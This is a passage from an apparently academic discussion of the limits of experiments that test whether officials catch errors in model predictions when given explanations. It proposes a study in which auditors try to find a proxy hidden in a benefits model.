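Most of these experiments lasted about an hour and did not affect real applicants. An official who works with a model for two years may learn where it goes wrong or may stop checking it, and researchers cannot tell which from a session with a dozen apartments. Participants usually cannot call an employer, ask for payslips or consult a colleague, although these may be an official's best ways of finding an error. They also do not risk their jobs by overruling a model. The Colorado trial avoided these problems, but it did not vary the explanation.

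The experiments also mostly test whether people spot a wrong prediction in a single case. A regulator looks for a fault that runs through thousands of cases, and has weeks, specialist help and the legal power to demand more information. None of the studies above tested regulators or auditors on this task, so officials' poor results with explanations may not apply to them. An experiment could hide a proxy in a benefits model, then give one group of auditors the model's error rates and another group the same rates plus its inputs and weights. Counting how many in each group found the proxy, and how many reported one in a model that had none, would test the argument from compliance far more directly than another study of apartment prices.
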